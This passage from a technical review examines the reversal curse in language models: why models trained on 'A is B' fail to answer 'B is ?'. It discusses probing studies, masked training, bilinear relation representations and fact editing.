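| LLaMA2-7B, name-first facts, finding the name | Open question | Four options |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 0.3% | 64.8% |
| Predicting hidden words | 92.1% | 55.2% |

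The model had learned to get from description to name, but its multiple-choice score went down. The 13-billion-parameter version showed the same pattern. The new method also changed how attention works in the network, so the two rows differ in more than the converse link. Still, a test of two-way association should give a higher score to the model that can answer in both directions.

### What recognition does and doesn't establish

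Lin and colleagues conclude that the reversal curse is more likely a failure of backward recall. They treat the multiple-choice results as a counterexample to the claim that models can't understand the equivalence of "A is B" and "B is A". Calderon and colleagues reach a similar view from WikiProfile, where converse questions were no harder than forward ones in multiple choice. They argue that a model without two-way knowledge should struggle with converse questions in any format. That doesn't follow, because a model with a purely one-way record could check each candidate answer, which would produce the same difference between formats.

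Their view still has much to support it. The weights clearly contain enough information to identify the person, and the model can use it to answer a question that reverses the training order, without reading the original statement. So it has learned more than how to continue one sentence. Anyone who can supply a short list of candidates can get a useful answer, and for that purpose it hardly matters whether the network checks the names or follows a converse link. In this practical sense, "failure of recall" is a fair description of what happens with name-first facts.

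The claim that the model stores one shared record of each fact is harder to defend. A shared record should support recognition whichever way the fact was taught, yet description-first facts were close to chance in both directions. Even if the model could use the record only when starting from a name, questions that start from the name should work. Direction-specific records are the simpler explanation for these planted facts. WikiProfile can't show which explanation is right for real facts, some of which may well have two separate records.

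### Words that occur together

A model might also pick the right name only because that name and the words of the description appeared together in training. Such an association would have no direction and involve no understanding of how the person and the description are related. Lin and colleagues reply that the description-first results and the written reasoning suggest this association does not fully explain the model's correct choices.

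The description-first results are the stronger part of the reply. Names and descriptions occurred together just as regularly in those sentences, so an undirected association should have produced good scores there too. But the reply doesn't rule out a one-way association from a name to the words that usually follow it, which is all that candidate checking needs.

Zhang, Li and Wu (2024), in *Co-occurrence is not Factual Association in Language Models*, fine-tuned models on invented facts about countries, capital cities and animals, such as that Copperton is famous for its lion. After training on plain statements in ten wordings each, LLaMA 3 8B answered 100% of simple forward questions correctly, but only 58.2% of multiple-choice questions in the same direction. It also gave the right answer about the same probability when "is" in a statement was changed to "is not", so it had learned which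 words go together but little about what the statement asserted.

Zhang and colleagues also wrote passages that made the connection indirectly, for example by giving each of several cities a colour and then stating the colour of the country's capital. After training on these passages, the model scored 98.8% on multiple-choice questions. When the researchers undid the fine-tuning layer by layer, they found that multiple-choice answers depended on changes in the lowest third of the network, while open answers learned from plain statements depended mainly on the middle layers. This may partly explain why a model can produce an answer that it fails to recognise.

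Lin and colleagues' questions can't show whether a model has learned the relation itself, because each person has only one description. A better test would include a wrong answer naming someone connected to the same thing in a different way. For example, if training also introduced a critic who had reviewed Daphne Barrington's film, a model that relied on association alone would have difficulty distinguishing the critic from the director.

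### Testing for candidate checking

Candidate checking predicts a model's mistakes as well as its successes. A tester can measure how probable the description is after each of the four names, outside any multiple-choice question, and apply Bayes' rule to the results. If the model is comparing forward links, its wrong answers should tend to be the names that make the description most probable. These forward probabilities should be much less useful for predicting which wrong name it picks if it is using a converse link.

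A model could also answer correctly by elimination. Each wrong option in Lin and colleagues' test had its own description, so a model could reject the three people it knew and choose the fourth without remembering anything about that person. A tester could check for this by replacing the correct name with one that never appeared in training. If the model regularly chose the unfamiliar name, it would be eliminating the others.

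A thinking model can write its own list of options for an open converse question. Chaudhry and colleagues print a full example, in which the model had to name the free-diver who swam with the mythical Kraken. It recalled 22 other invented people and what each was known for, rejecting them one by one, before it recalled Dominic Mullins and recognised the description. It then considered another free-diver, who had reached the bottom of the Mariana Trench, and rejected him because his description didn't mention the Kraken.

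The model's training examples followed instructions that allowed it to recall only facts about the person currently under consideration. The trace therefore shows that forward links can be enough, but it is poor evidence of how other models reason. However, Gekhman and colleagues noticed that models without this training also tend to list candidate answers in their reasoning. The study's fact lists may have worked partly by including such candidates, because the correct name could remain in a list if it had appeared in passing.

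A direct test would be to turn thinking off and put a list of names, with no facts about them, before an open converse question. One version of the list would include the right name, another would leave it out, and a third would replace the names with meaningless text of the same length. If only the list with the right name helped as much as thinking does, the model would mainly need candidates to check. If the list without the right name helped just as much, the model would have to be finding the name another way, possibly through a converse link that extra computation makes easier to use.

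## Looking inside the model for a fact it does not state

Judging only from models' answers, Calderon and colleagues describe the reversal curse as a problem of recall. If they are right, a model that can't name Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son may still hold some trace of his name, and researchers might find it by examining the network directly. As a network processes a prompt, each layer computes a hidden state for every token, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers that later layers use. A probe is a small classifier that researchers train to detect one kind of information in these states.

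### What "present" can mean

A model that has learned a forward fact always contains the converse in a weak sense, because checking every possible person would eventually find the right one. A telephone directory sorted by name likewise contains the owner of every number, but a reader might have to go through the whole book to find one. No experiment could show that the converse is absent in this sense, so claiming that it is present gives very little information.

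A more useful claim is that the hidden states identify the subject when the prompt gives only the object and the relation. If a simple probe could decode "Tom Cruise" from the hidden state after "Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son is", the network would have retrieved the name and failed only to output it.

The probe has to be simple because a powerful one could supply the answer itself. A large probe could learn a list of mothers and sons from its training examples, then use it to name Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son from any hidden state that identifies her. *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* (Villuri, Shaik and Doboli, 2026) therefore defines what a model knows by how well a linear classifier, which only adds up weighted numbers, can predict it from a hidden state.

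A probe can find information that the network doesn't use. To test whether the network uses it, a researcher has to change the network's internal state and see whether the answer changes.

### How to probe for a converse

A tester would start with planted facts that the model learned only with the name first and can recall when given the name. The prompt must contain the object but not the subject, as in "The director of 'A Journey Through Time' is". The tester would record the hidden state at every layer, both at the end of the film's title and at the end of the prompt, where the model is about to write the name. One position may not be enough because, if Wang and Sun are right, the network represents a person it has read about differently from a person it is about to name.

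The tester must also choose what the probe predicts. It could predict first names, if the tester invents people who share a limited set of them, but an ordinary classifier can't output a full name that was missing from its training examples. Or it could predict the state that the network computes on reading "Daphne Barrington", and the tester could check whether the prediction is closer to her state than to other people's. Putting candidate names in the prompt would defeat the purpose, since the model might then need only its forward links.

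Researchers train the probe on some facts and test it on others, and no person or film should appear in both sets. Marriage needs extra care because either spouse can be the subject of a question. Gekhman and colleagues made sure that no subject of a training question was the answer to a test question, or vice versa. Otherwise a probe could learn about a marriage from a training question about one spouse and get credit for finding the same fact when tested on the other.

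The tester then needs to know how well a probe could score without the fact. In Allen-Zhu and Li's biographies, 13.7% of companies have their headquarters in New York, so a probe that always answers "New York" gets the work city right that often. In the invented families in *Bilinear representation mitigates reversal curse and enables consistent model editing* (2025), the family name narrows a husband down to three candidates, so a probe that uses only the family name can be right one time in three.

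Shuffled facts are a good control for clues in the names and wording. The tester trains a second copy of the model on the same names and descriptions, paired at random, then tests whether the same kind of probe can identify the original pairs. Any success the probe has on this copy must come from the names and wording, because the copy never saw the original facts.

Villuri and colleagues used a similar control on a logic task, in which a probe had to predict whether a conclusion followed from its premises. Their score is the chance that the probe rates a valid conclusion above an invalid one, so guessing gives 0.5. The probe scored 0.962 with the right premises and 0.828 with premises from another problem, so much of its success came from the conclusions themselves.

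*Masked by Consensus* (2026) compares probes that predict whether a model will answer correctly, using either that model's own internal states or another model's. On factual questions where the models disagreed, using the model's own states gave an advantage of about 5%, but on mathematics it gave none. For planted facts, a natural comparison is the same model before it learned them.

### A causal check on forward facts

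In *Learning a Fact Is Not Learning How to Retrieve It*, Jang, Kim and Lee (2026) changed a model's hidden states to recover facts that it had learned but could not produce when prompted with some wordings. They trained Pythia-410M, a small open model, on the capitals of 1,000 invented countries, always in the form "The capital of X is Y." On a test sample, the model completed "The capital of X is" correctly 99.5% of the time, but never completed "- Capital of X:" correctly.

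The researchers then replaced the hidden state just before the answer in the failing prompt with the corresponding state from the working prompt. Accuracy rose from 0% to 96.3%. Substituting a random state of the same size had no effect, and neither did replacing the state at the country's name.

A further experiment largely rules out the possibility that the swap worked only because the state from the working prompt already contained the capital. Instead of swapping states, the researchers added one fixed direction (the same list of numbers for every country) to the state in the failing prompt. Accuracy reached 92.1%, or 91.0% when they derived the direction from facts about birth years. A direction shared by all countries can't contain each country's capital, so the capitals must have come from what the model had already learned.

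This is a clear case of a model holding a fact, in a useful sense, that a particular prompt fails to elicit. But both prompts name the country and ask for the capital, so the experiment tests the effect of wording and doesn't test whether the model can name the country when given the capital.

### Right answers that never appear

In *Inside-Out*, Gekhman and colleagues compared what models can express with what a probe can find in their hidden states. They define knowledge by how a model ranks possible answers. Let $A$ be the correct answers to a question $q$, including different ways of writing the same name, and $W$ the plausible wrong ones. A scoring method $S$ then earns

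$$K_q = \frac{1}{|A|\,|W|}\sum_{a \in A}\sum_{w \in W}\mathbf{1}[S(q,a) > S(q,w)],$$

the share of correct-incorrect pairs in which the correct answer scores higher.

One of their example questions is which company makes the Volvo B58, a bus. BMW makes an engine also called the B58. The candidate answers included two correct ones ("Volvo" and "Volvo Buses") and four wrong ones, which makes eight pairs of a correct and a wrong answer. Gemma 2 9B was more likely to write the correct answer in three of the pairs. When the researchers showed the model each answer and asked whether it was correct, the correct answer ranked higher in five. A probe ranked the correct answer higher in all eight.

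The full study tested three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters on roughly 1,700 questions about spouses, manufacturers, record labels and authors. For each question, the researchers sampled 1,000 answers and added the reference answer if it wasn't among them. Three external scores used only the model's output probabilities: the probability of writing the answer, the same probability adjusted for length, and the probability of calling the answer correct when asked. The internal score came from a linear probe on the model's hidden state after it had processed the question and a candidate answer.

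They trained the probe mostly on questions the model could answer, pairing its correct answer with a wrong one it had also produced. If they had just labelled each of the model's answers right or wrong, the probe might have learned to detect unfamiliar questions instead of correct answers. Similarly, experiments in *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (2025) suggest that hidden states mainly reflect whether a model is recalling something it has learned, and that false answers based on strong associations can come from nearly the same internal process as true ones. Comparing several answers to the same question reduces this risk but doesn't remove it.

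The probe measured more knowledge than the best external score for every model and relation. The average relative gap was 40%. With a gap of that size, if the external score ranked 50% of pairs correctly, the probe would rank 70% correctly. The gap ranged from 14% for Llama to 57% for Gemma.

For 56% of questions, all 1,000 sampled answers were wrong. For 9% of all questions, the probe ranked the reference answer above every wrong candidate even though the model never produced it. The figure is 7.2% if it includes only questions where the model never produced a correct answer in any wording and gave the reference answer a probability below 1%.

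The probe's training may have inflated these figures somewhat. Its correct examples all matched the reference answer exactly, while its wrong ones were sampled at a high temperature, which makes unlikely text more common. The probe may have learned to score neatly written names higher, and the added reference answers are usually neat. A tester could check this by also adding a decoy, the reference answer to a different question, and counting how often the probe ranks the decoy first.

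These are all forward questions, so the results show that a model can hold an answer it almost never writes, but not that it holds missing converses in the same way. Running the same test on converse questions wouldn't show this either, because the probe reads the hidden state after the model has seen a candidate name. A high score for "Tom Cruise" could come from the forward link from his name to his mother's.

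### When the outputs already contain the answer

Villuri and colleagues argue that much of what researchers call hidden knowledge is visible in a model's output scores. Qwen3-0.6B answered "YES" to all 1,200 of their logic questions, although the correct answer to half was "NO". A probe separated valid from invalid conclusions with a score of 0.964, but the difference between the model's output scores for "YES" and "NO" alone separated them with a score of 0.887. This difference was usually larger for valid conclusions, but it was always on the "YES" side of the cut-off. Moving the cut-off raised accuracy from 50% to 81%. In an 8-billion-parameter model, the probe scored only 0.008 higher than the output scores did.

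A misplaced cut-off can't explain the gap in *Inside-Out*, because $K_q$ depends only on the order of the answers, and adding the same amount to every score leaves that order unchanged. The format of the verdict might explain part of it, because the model had to reply "A" for correct or "B" for incorrect. Villuri and colleagues found that arbitrary letters can confuse a model badly, in one case producing a score of 0.03, an almost perfectly reversed ranking. Nothing that extreme happened in *Inside-Out*, where asking for a verdict beat the other external scores every time, but asking for words instead of letters might have narrowed the gap.

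Comparing output scores with a probe gives three possible results for a converse question:

| Output scores favour the right name | Probe finds the right name | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | The model has the answer but fails to write it |
| no | yes | The answer is in the hidden states but doesn't reach the output |
| no | no | The answer is absent, or the probe has missed it |

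For planted facts, Berglund and colleagues found no sign of the right name in the output scores, so adjusting the cut-off would not help. Only a probe could distinguish between the cases in the last two rows.

### Where a model stores a biography

In Part 3.1 of *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu and Li used probes to find out what a model connects each fact to. They fed it biographies from its training data and stopped at six points, each just before one of the person's attributes. At each point, they trained a linear probe on the last layer to predict all six attributes. As part of the probe, they also allowed small changes to how the network represents its input tokens.

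With one biography per person, the probe predicted the employer correctly about 2% of the time until the word just before the employer's name, where its accuracy jumped to nearly 100%. Always guessing the most common employer would have scored 1.5%. The model had memorised the text, but it connected the employer to all the preceding facts together rather than to the person alone. With five shuffled and differently worded biographies per person, the probe predicted all six attributes almost perfectly before the biography had stated any of them.

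A second probe used only the person's full name. Its accuracy closely followed the model's accuracy on forward questions about people left out of fine-tuning. The varied biographies had raised the model's accuracy on those questions from 9.7% to 96.6%. Rewording the biographies without changing the order of the sentences raised it only to 41%. Shuffling the sentences probably helps because it makes the preceding facts an unreliable guide to what comes next, while the name still comes before every attribute. Training would then attach the attributes to the name, so the model could retrieve them when a question contains the name.

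Training on text about other people also improved accuracy. For a group of people with one biography each, accuracy was 4.4%. It rose to 86.8% when Allen-Zhu and Li added varied biographies of 100,000 other people to the training data, without changing the text about the first group. The model seems to have learned to attach facts to names in general.

This habit does not help the model answer the converse question, because the name comes first in every version of the biography and the model never has to predict it from the attributes.

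### Direct tests of the converse

There is very little direct evidence on whether a model that fails to state the converse of a fact still represents it internally. No published study appears to have trained a probe to read the subject from the object after one-way training, or to have tested whether a model learns the converse of a known fact faster than a new fact.

The closest substitute is Allen-Zhu and Li's converse experiment on invented biographies, where accuracy was near zero. It resembles a probe test because the models were trained on questions about half of the people and tested on the other half. First names came from a pool of 400, so the models could learn the names they needed from the first half. Random guessing would get the first names of about 125 of the 50,000 people in the test right, or 0.25%.

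Fine-tuning is more flexible than a linear probe because it can change the network itself. But the test measures only the final answer, so it could miss a trace of the fact in the middle layers if fine-tuning did not train the model to use it in its answer.

Models can handle unfamiliar wordings of a fact, which is another reason to think that something is missing when they fail on its converse. Jang and colleagues first trained a model on other countries' capitals in five different wordings, then taught it new capitals as plain statements. It completed "- Capital of X:" correctly for 97.7% of the new facts, though that wording had appeared in neither stage. When the first stage used currencies instead of capitals, the model still got 90.0% right, and when it used incorrect capitals, 63.9%.

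Training on converses has no such effect on ordinary language models. Coda-Forno and colleagues trained models to predict the next token on data that stated many facts in both directions, and accuracy on the missing converses stayed near zero. This training should have helped if a converse were just another unfamiliar wording. The experiments used different models and data, so the comparison is only suggestive.

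Jang and colleagues' method could provide a more direct test. A researcher could train a model on some facts in both orders and find a direction in its hidden states that separates converse prompts that work from those that fail. The researcher could then add that direction to the hidden states while prompting the model for the converses of facts it was trained on in only one order. If the model produced the right names, it would already have contained the converses. Failure would not show that they were absent, because the researcher might have chosen the wrong direction.

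A relearning test might detect a trace too weak for a probe. The tester would teach the model the converses of facts it has already learned in the forward direction, and compare the number of training steps this takes with the number needed for new pairs of names. It would be better to make the new pairs from names that are equally familiar from other facts but have no partner yet. Shuffling the known names would produce pairs that contradict the forward facts, and this conflict could itself slow learning.

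The one-layer analyses by Jeon and colleagues and Zhu and colleagues predict that training on forward statements won't help a model learn the converses faster, because it leaves the relevant weights at their initial values. If a full-sized model did learn the converses faster after forward training, that would be evidence against applying these analyses to it. It wouldn't prove that the model had already stored the converse, since the forward link might make the converse easier to learn.

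### Why a failed probe does not prove absence

A probe can miss a fact that the model has stored. In models trained on one biography per person, Allen-Zhu and Li's name-only probe did badly on most attributes, yet the same models predicted the first token of each attribute with over 99% accuracy when given the preceding text. The facts were in the weights, but the name alone didn't bring them into the state that the probe read. A model's answer to a converse question could likewise depend on context that the tester's prompt leaves out.

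The information may also have a form that the probe can't read. Coda-Forno and colleagues note that their linear probes cannot rule out a more complicated connection between a fact and its converse. A more powerful probe might find such a connection, but it would also be more able to learn the answers itself. When Allen-Zhu and Li allowed small changes throughout the network on the data where their probes had failed, accuracy did not rise significantly.

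Small tests can easily miss weak traces of a fact. Suppose a probe could recover the right first name for 1% of people, four times the rate of guessing among 400 names. In a test on 50,000 people, it would get about 500 names right, compared with 125 by chance. In a test on 30 invented celebrities, it would have about a 74% chance of getting none right.

A failed probe is more informative if the same method succeeds where the answer should be present. Villuri and colleagues asked a model to track an ant's position on a grid. Their probe scored 0.70 on short paths and only 0.58 on long ones, so the weak result on long paths was not simply due to an inability to read positions. A test of converses could include facts that the model learned in both directions. If the probe reliably recovered names from those facts but did no better than chance on names from facts learned in one direction, the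 more likely explanation would be that the latter names were absent, at least for the layers and prompts tested.

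## Whether a model that passes holds one record of the fact or two

Some training methods produce models that can answer converse questions about facts they have read in only one order. Such a model might hold one record of each fact that it uses in both directions, or it might have formed two records from the same sentence, one for each direction. The score would be the same either way, so researchers have looked inside models that pass, and the results differ between models.

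### Training that hides words

Coda-Forno and colleagues compared two such methods. In masked language modelling, the method behind BERT, the network predicts blanked-out words in a sentence from the words on both sides. In masked fine-tuning, an ordinary left-to-right model reads a copy of the sentence with blanks and learns to predict the complete sentence that follows. One training text might be "___ is the director of 'A Journey Through Time'", followed by the same sentence with Daphne Barrington's name filled in. The model therefore reads the title of her film before it has to predict her name.

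The researchers trained small networks from scratch on three-symbol facts about 1,000 made-up entities. They also fine-tuned existing models on comparisons between nonsense words ("femp are more dangerous than glon") and on Berglund and colleagues' invented celebrities. They included many facts in both orders during training to show that the relations were reversible. They then tested the models on the converses of other facts, which had appeared only in forward order.

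| Facts | Masked language modelling | Masked fine-tuning | Either method, subject never hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three-symbol facts | 100% | 99.5% | 0% |
| Nonsense comparisons | 60.2% | 16.7% | 0% |
| Invented celebrities | 86.4% | 45.0% | 0% |

Models trained with ordinary next-token prediction scored near zero on all of these. The gap between the two masking methods is hard to interpret for the nonsense words and the celebrities, because the researchers used BERT-Large (340 million parameters) for one and Gemma 3 (4 billion) for the other.

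The last column gives the results when training could mask the relation and the object but never the subject. The networks still read the subject of every sentence but could no longer answer any converse questions. This suggests that masking works because a forward sentence with its subject blanked out is already a converse question in slightly different wording. A model that fills in "___ is the director of 'A Journey Through Time'" has practised going from the film to the name, so it doesn't need to invert anything at test time.

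The zeros could also arise because a celebrity's name appears only as a subject, so a model that never has to predict subjects is never trained to produce those names. The three-symbol facts are better evidence, because the same entities can be subjects in some facts and objects in others, so the networks should have been trained to produce most of them. The networks were also never trained on converse questions about any fact, so they might have held the right record without having learned to answer such questions. But next-token training did include the converses of thousands of other facts, and it failed too.

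Coda-Forno and colleagues found the same dependence in the forward direction. They trained a network with masked language modelling on forward sentences but never masked the object. The network scored 0% when tested on the object, although the object had been in its input at every training step and had helped it predict other masked words. Learning to answer in either direction therefore did not teach the other.

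One result fits less well with two fully independent records. In masked fine-tuning on the three-symbol facts, hiding the subject some of the time was nearly enough for success, but in masked language modelling only the variant that hid both subjects and objects succeeded reliably. Practice on the forward answer apparently helped the network give the converse one. It may have strengthened something that both directions use, or just made the network better at this kind of exercise.

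The networks had also learned more than an association between two names. When a prompt put the object of a fact in the subject's place, they never answered with the original subject. For example, after learning that "femp are more dangerous than glon", they never completed "glon are more dangerous than ___" with "femp". Coda-Forno and colleagues concede that, judged by behaviour alone, this could be called latent learning, and that whether the network uses separate memories is then a debate about implementation.

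### Distances between the two directions

To settle that debate, the researchers compared activations inside the network's feed-forward blocks, the parts of each layer that other work has described as a memory. They recorded the activations for a forward question and for its converse, each time at the position where the network was about to give its answer. They then measured the cosine distance between the two sets of activations, which is 0 if they point in the same direction and 1 if they are at right angles. Averaged over 20 facts, the distance between a fact and its converse was large in every layer. In the network trained by masked language modelling, the converse was about as far from the fact as an unrelated fact was.

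Coda-Forno and colleagues read this as a sign of two records. But even a network with a single record would need different states at the point where they measured, just before it wrote its answer. A forward question and its converse have different answers, so one state has to lead to "Daphne Barrington" and the other to "A Journey Through Time".

Suppose each state is the sum of a part that comes from a shared record and a part that prepares the answer, and that the answer parts have nothing in common. If the shared part accounts for a tenth of each state's squared length, the cosine distance between the two states is 0.9, and they look almost unrelated. Two unrelated facts would be at a distance of 1, so a careful comparison could still reveal the record. But two facts with the same relation may have similar states because their questions share a word, and using such pairs as the baseline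 would make the converse look distant. A better baseline would be the distance between a fact and the converse of a different fact with the same relation.

In their other test, they checked whether reversing a fact always moves the model's state in a characteristic direction. They subtracted the state for the converse from the state for the fact, did the same for pairs of facts that were not converses, and trained a linear classifier to tell the two kinds of difference apart. The classifier would detect such a direction if there were one. When the model had been trained with masked fine-tuning, the classifier couldn't distinguish converses from unrelated facts. When the model had been trained with masked language modelling, the classifier mainly confused converses with other facts about the same subject.

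The distances suggest that masked fine-tuning organises facts more by their subject, but the classifier results suggest that masked language modelling does. The paper's discussion adopts the conclusion from the classifier.

Besides nonlinear connections between a fact and its converse, the classifier can miss some perfectly regular linear ones. Imagine that a network represents each fact by two numbers, and that reversing the fact swaps them:

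| Fact | Converse | Difference |
|---|---|---|
| (3, 1) | (1, 3) | (2, −2) |
| (1, 4) | (4, 1) | (−3, 3) |
| (5, 4) | (4, 5) | (1, −1) |

A rule that exchanges the roles of the two entities is simple, and a network that used it would need only one record. But the differences it produces point in opposite directions and average to zero, as differences between randomly chosen facts do. Logistic regression, the kind of classifier the researchers used, learns nothing when the two groups have the same average. So the test excludes a constant offset but not an exchange of roles, which is what one would expect a converse to involve.

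The strongest evidence that a model holds two records of a fact comes from the training experiments, in which models had to be trained on each direction separately. The measurements inside the network are consistent with two records but do little to rule out a single one.

### One sentence, two entries

Researchers can see the entries directly in a one-layer network. Jeon and colleagues studied masked diffusion models, which learn by filling in blanks and write text by filling in a fully blank page in any order. They asked why learning to fill in "___ is B" should help a model fill in "B is ___". The missing word is A in both, but the second blank comes after B, where the model has never seen a blank for this fact.

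Their answer separates what a word contributes from how much attention the blank pays to it. If B stands at position $j$ and the blank at position $i$, B adds

$$\alpha_{i,j}\,Y_{A,B}$$

to the score for A. The weight $Y_{A,B}$ records how strongly B supports A, and the attention $\alpha_{i,j}$ depends on where the two stand. Training on "___ is B" raises $Y_{A,B}$. When the blank moves to the other side, only the attention changes, and the model can use the same stored weight.

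This works only if what a word contributes in the network doesn't depend on the word's position. Jeon and colleagues tested this by changing only how the network encodes position. They used pairs of letters such as "d" and "D", separated and surrounded by zeros, and always put the lowercase letter first in training. The table shows how accurately the network recovered the lowercase letter in sequences of ten symbols.

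| Model | Trained order | Reversed order |
|---|---|---|
| Left-to-right | 99.8% | 0.0% |
| Masked, position added to each word's content | 98.3% | 11.5% |
| Masked, position rotates the attention comparison (RoPE) | 99.3% | 43.1% |
| Masked, position adds a fixed bonus or penalty to attention (ALiBi) | 99.7% | 99.8% |

All three masked models were trained on the same exercises, so hiding words during training can't by itself explain why a model passes. The model must also be able to access the stored weight from the new position.

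The model uses the weight $Y_{A,B}$ for both word orders, but only to predict A from B. For the forward question, which gives A and asks for B, it uses $Y_{B,A}$, a different weight in the same table. Masked training learns both weights, so a model of this kind passes with two records of the fact, one for each direction, and each record works in more than one wording.

Full-size diffusion models also seem to store the two directions of a fact separately. In *Factual Access States in Diffusion Language Models*, Guo, Mao and Guo (2026) changed facts in two such models in the forward direction only, and scores on the converse questions barely changed (22.5% against 22.4% in one model, 20.1% against 20.3% in the other).

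### Families in which the converse comes free

*Bilinear representation mitigates reversal curse and enables consistent model editing* describes left-to-right models that pass without any hidden words. The researchers invented 1,000 families of ten people over three generations, linked by eight relations: husband, wife, father, mother, son, daughter, brother and sister. For half of the families, the training text included all 36 facts about each family. For the other half, it left out the 12 facts that named someone's father or mother, and the researchers tested the models on those missing facts.

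The model could infer a boy's missing father from the fact that a certain man has that boy as a son. This takes a little more than forming the converse, because the training text also says that the boy is his mother's son, so the model has to pick the parent who is a man. It can learn who is a man from the marriages or perhaps from the first names.

The training text was also unusually helpful. Each document gave one family's facts in random order, and each family had 1,000 such documents. In the complete families, the model therefore often had to predict a boy's father just after the text stated that the man had this son. Models trained on scattered sentences about strangers don't get this kind of training example.

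The researchers trained 27 models with 206 million parameters each, using nine levels of weight decay and three random starting points at each level. Weight decay shrinks every weight slightly at each training step, so a weight stays large only if the training text keeps reinforcing it. This favours economical solutions. Every model learned the training facts perfectly, but with weight decay below 1.0 every model did badly on the missing parents. At higher levels, some models became nearly perfect on the missing parents, while others still did badly.

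Each family contains three fathers, so a model that had learned only which people were fathers would be right a third of the time. The researchers compared models that scored below 40%, close to that level, with models that scored above 98%.

They then looked for a mathematical form that would link the hidden states of two related people. For each relation $r$ they fitted a matrix $M_r$ so that the score

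$$f_r(s,o) = s^{\top} M_r\, o$$

came out near 1 for true facts and near 0 for false ones. Here $s$ and $o$ are the hidden states, lists of 896 numbers, that a layer computes at the end of the two people's names. The score is bilinear, meaning that it is linear in each of the two states when the other stays fixed. The researchers fitted the matrices on 125 families and tested them on 125 others.

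In the models that passed, the matrices' accuracy at identifying the right relative peaked above 95%, in layers 6 to 9. In the models that failed, it stayed near or below the one-third baseline in every layer. Two simpler forms did poorly in both groups. In one, a relation adds a fixed list of numbers to a person's state, and in the other, it applies a fixed linear map.

### Why transposing the matrix inverts the relation

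The bilinear form handles converses neatly. The score is a single number, and a number doesn't change when it is transposed, so

$$s^{\top} M\, o = (s^{\top} M\, o)^{\top} = o^{\top} M^{\top} s.$$

If a matrix $M$ scores how well $o$ fits as the husband of $s$, then $M^{\top}$, the same matrix with its rows and columns exchanged, scores how well $s$ fits as the wife of $o$, so one matrix is enough for both relations.

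Take a couple from the invented families, Emily and Curtis, and give them states of two numbers each:

$$\text{Emily} = \begin{pmatrix}1\\0\end{pmatrix},\quad \text{Curtis} = \begin{pmatrix}0\\1\end{pmatrix},\quad M_{\text{husband}} = \begin{pmatrix}0&1\\0&0\end{pmatrix},\quad M_{\text{husband}}^{\top} = \begin{pmatrix}0&0\\1&0\end{pmatrix}.$$

| Statement | Calculation | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Emily's husband is Curtis | $\text{Emily}^{\top} M_{\text{husband}}\,\text{Curtis}$ | 1 |
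| Curtis's husband is Emily | $\text{Curtis}^{\top} M_{\text{husband}}\,\text{Emily}$ | 0 |
| Curtis's wife is Emily | $\text{Curtis}^{\top} M_{\text{husband}}^{\top}\,\text{Emily}$ | 1 |
| Emily's wife is Curtis | $\text{Emily}^{\top} M_{\text{husband}}^{\top}\,\text{Curtis}$ | 0 |

The matrix has a direction, so unlike an undirected association between Emily and Curtis, it rules out the false statement made by swapping only their names.

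The researchers checked that transposing the fitted matrix for "husband" gave a good matrix for "wife", and likewise for the other inverse pairs they tried. In the models that passed, it did. But this adds almost nothing to the earlier result, because the fitting method guarantees it. The method chooses $M_r$ to minimise

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\lVert X_r - A M_r A^{\top}\rVert^2 + \tfrac{\lambda}{2}\lVert M_r\rVert^2,$$

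where the rows of $A$ are the people's hidden states and $X_r$ is a table with a 1 for every true fact. The table for "wife" is the transpose of the table for "husband", and transposing a matrix doesn't change its size. So if $M$ is the best fit for "husband", $M^{\top}$ is the best fit for "wife", whatever network the states came from. The two could differ only because the researchers chose $\lambda$, which penalises large entries, separately for each relation.

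A person's father is the husband of that person's mother, and in the models that passed, the product of the matrices for "mother" and "husband" picked out fathers accurately. The product works well only if the states of different people overlap little in the directions the matrices use.

Even an accurate matrix doesn't prove that the model has a shared record. The score uses both people's states, so it tests whether they match, much as a multiple-choice question does. Suppose Emily's state contains her own name and her husband's, while Curtis's contains only his own. A matrix that compares the husband's name in one state with the person's own name in the other would give this couple a score of 1, and would work for every other family too. Its transpose would confirm equally well that Emily is Curtis's wife. Yet a network given only Curtis's name would have no information about Emily.

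The researchers also fitted and tested the matrices only on families whose facts all appeared in the training text. The models could therefore have learned the two directions of each marriage separately, and the result doesn't show how the models represented the missing parents.

The difference between the models still needs explaining. Those that failed on the missing parents had learned all the marriages in the training text, but the matrices didn't recover those marriages from the models' states. Perhaps these models look up a husband only when they reach the word "husband", while the successful models gather information about a person's relatives as soon as they read the name. If so, success with the matrices would be a sign of a better-organised network, but it wouldn't show how many records of a fact the network keeps.

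### Edits that reach the converse

Changing a fact gives more direct evidence, because a change to one of two separate records should leave the other unchanged. The researchers briefly trained a model on a single sentence that gave a married woman a different husband. They changed only one weight matrix in one layer, and tried each of the 12 layers in turn. They made 50 such edits per model.

Nearly all the models learned who the new husband was. They then had to say who his wife was, who his children were, and who the children's father was, all of which the change should affect. Models that had passed the test on missing parents mostly gave the updated answers, while those that had failed it almost never did. The models that had passed also preserved unrelated facts better.

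This is the study's best evidence that the two directions share something. A single sentence stating the new fact in one direction changed the model's answer to the converse question, although the model had earlier learned the old answer from text in both orders. If the model had two independent records, the old wife's name should have remained in one of them.

In real life, a woman who remarries doesn't change who her children's father is, so the test rewards an inference that holds only in this small world. The researchers also report that a model's best matrix accuracy predicts how well its edits spread, with an $R^2$ of 0.939. But the models fall largely into two groups, one good at both and one bad at both, so the high $R^2$ is weaker evidence than it would be if the models were spread evenly along a scale.

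The edits spread best when the researchers changed layers 1 to 4, and the matrices worked best in layers 6 to 9. The researchers suggest that an edit has to affect a person's state while the network is still building it. If so, the fact is stored earlier in the network, and the matrices describe something the network computes from it.

### Recognising the person on both sides

The results on invented families don't explain why most models fail to become like this. Wang and Sun connect the reversal curse to what cognitive scientists call the binding problem, which is how a mind or network ties separate pieces of information to the same thing. Their transformers learned missing converses when each entity had its own vector, but not when the networks had to read and write names. The networks can evidently reverse facts as long as they don't also have to work out which entity is which.

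One proposed cause of failure on converse questions is inconsistency between how a network reads a name and how it writes one. Nothing in training makes the state it forms on reading "Tom Cruise" agree with the state from which it writes his name, so what it learns when he is the subject of a sentence may not help it give his name as an answer.

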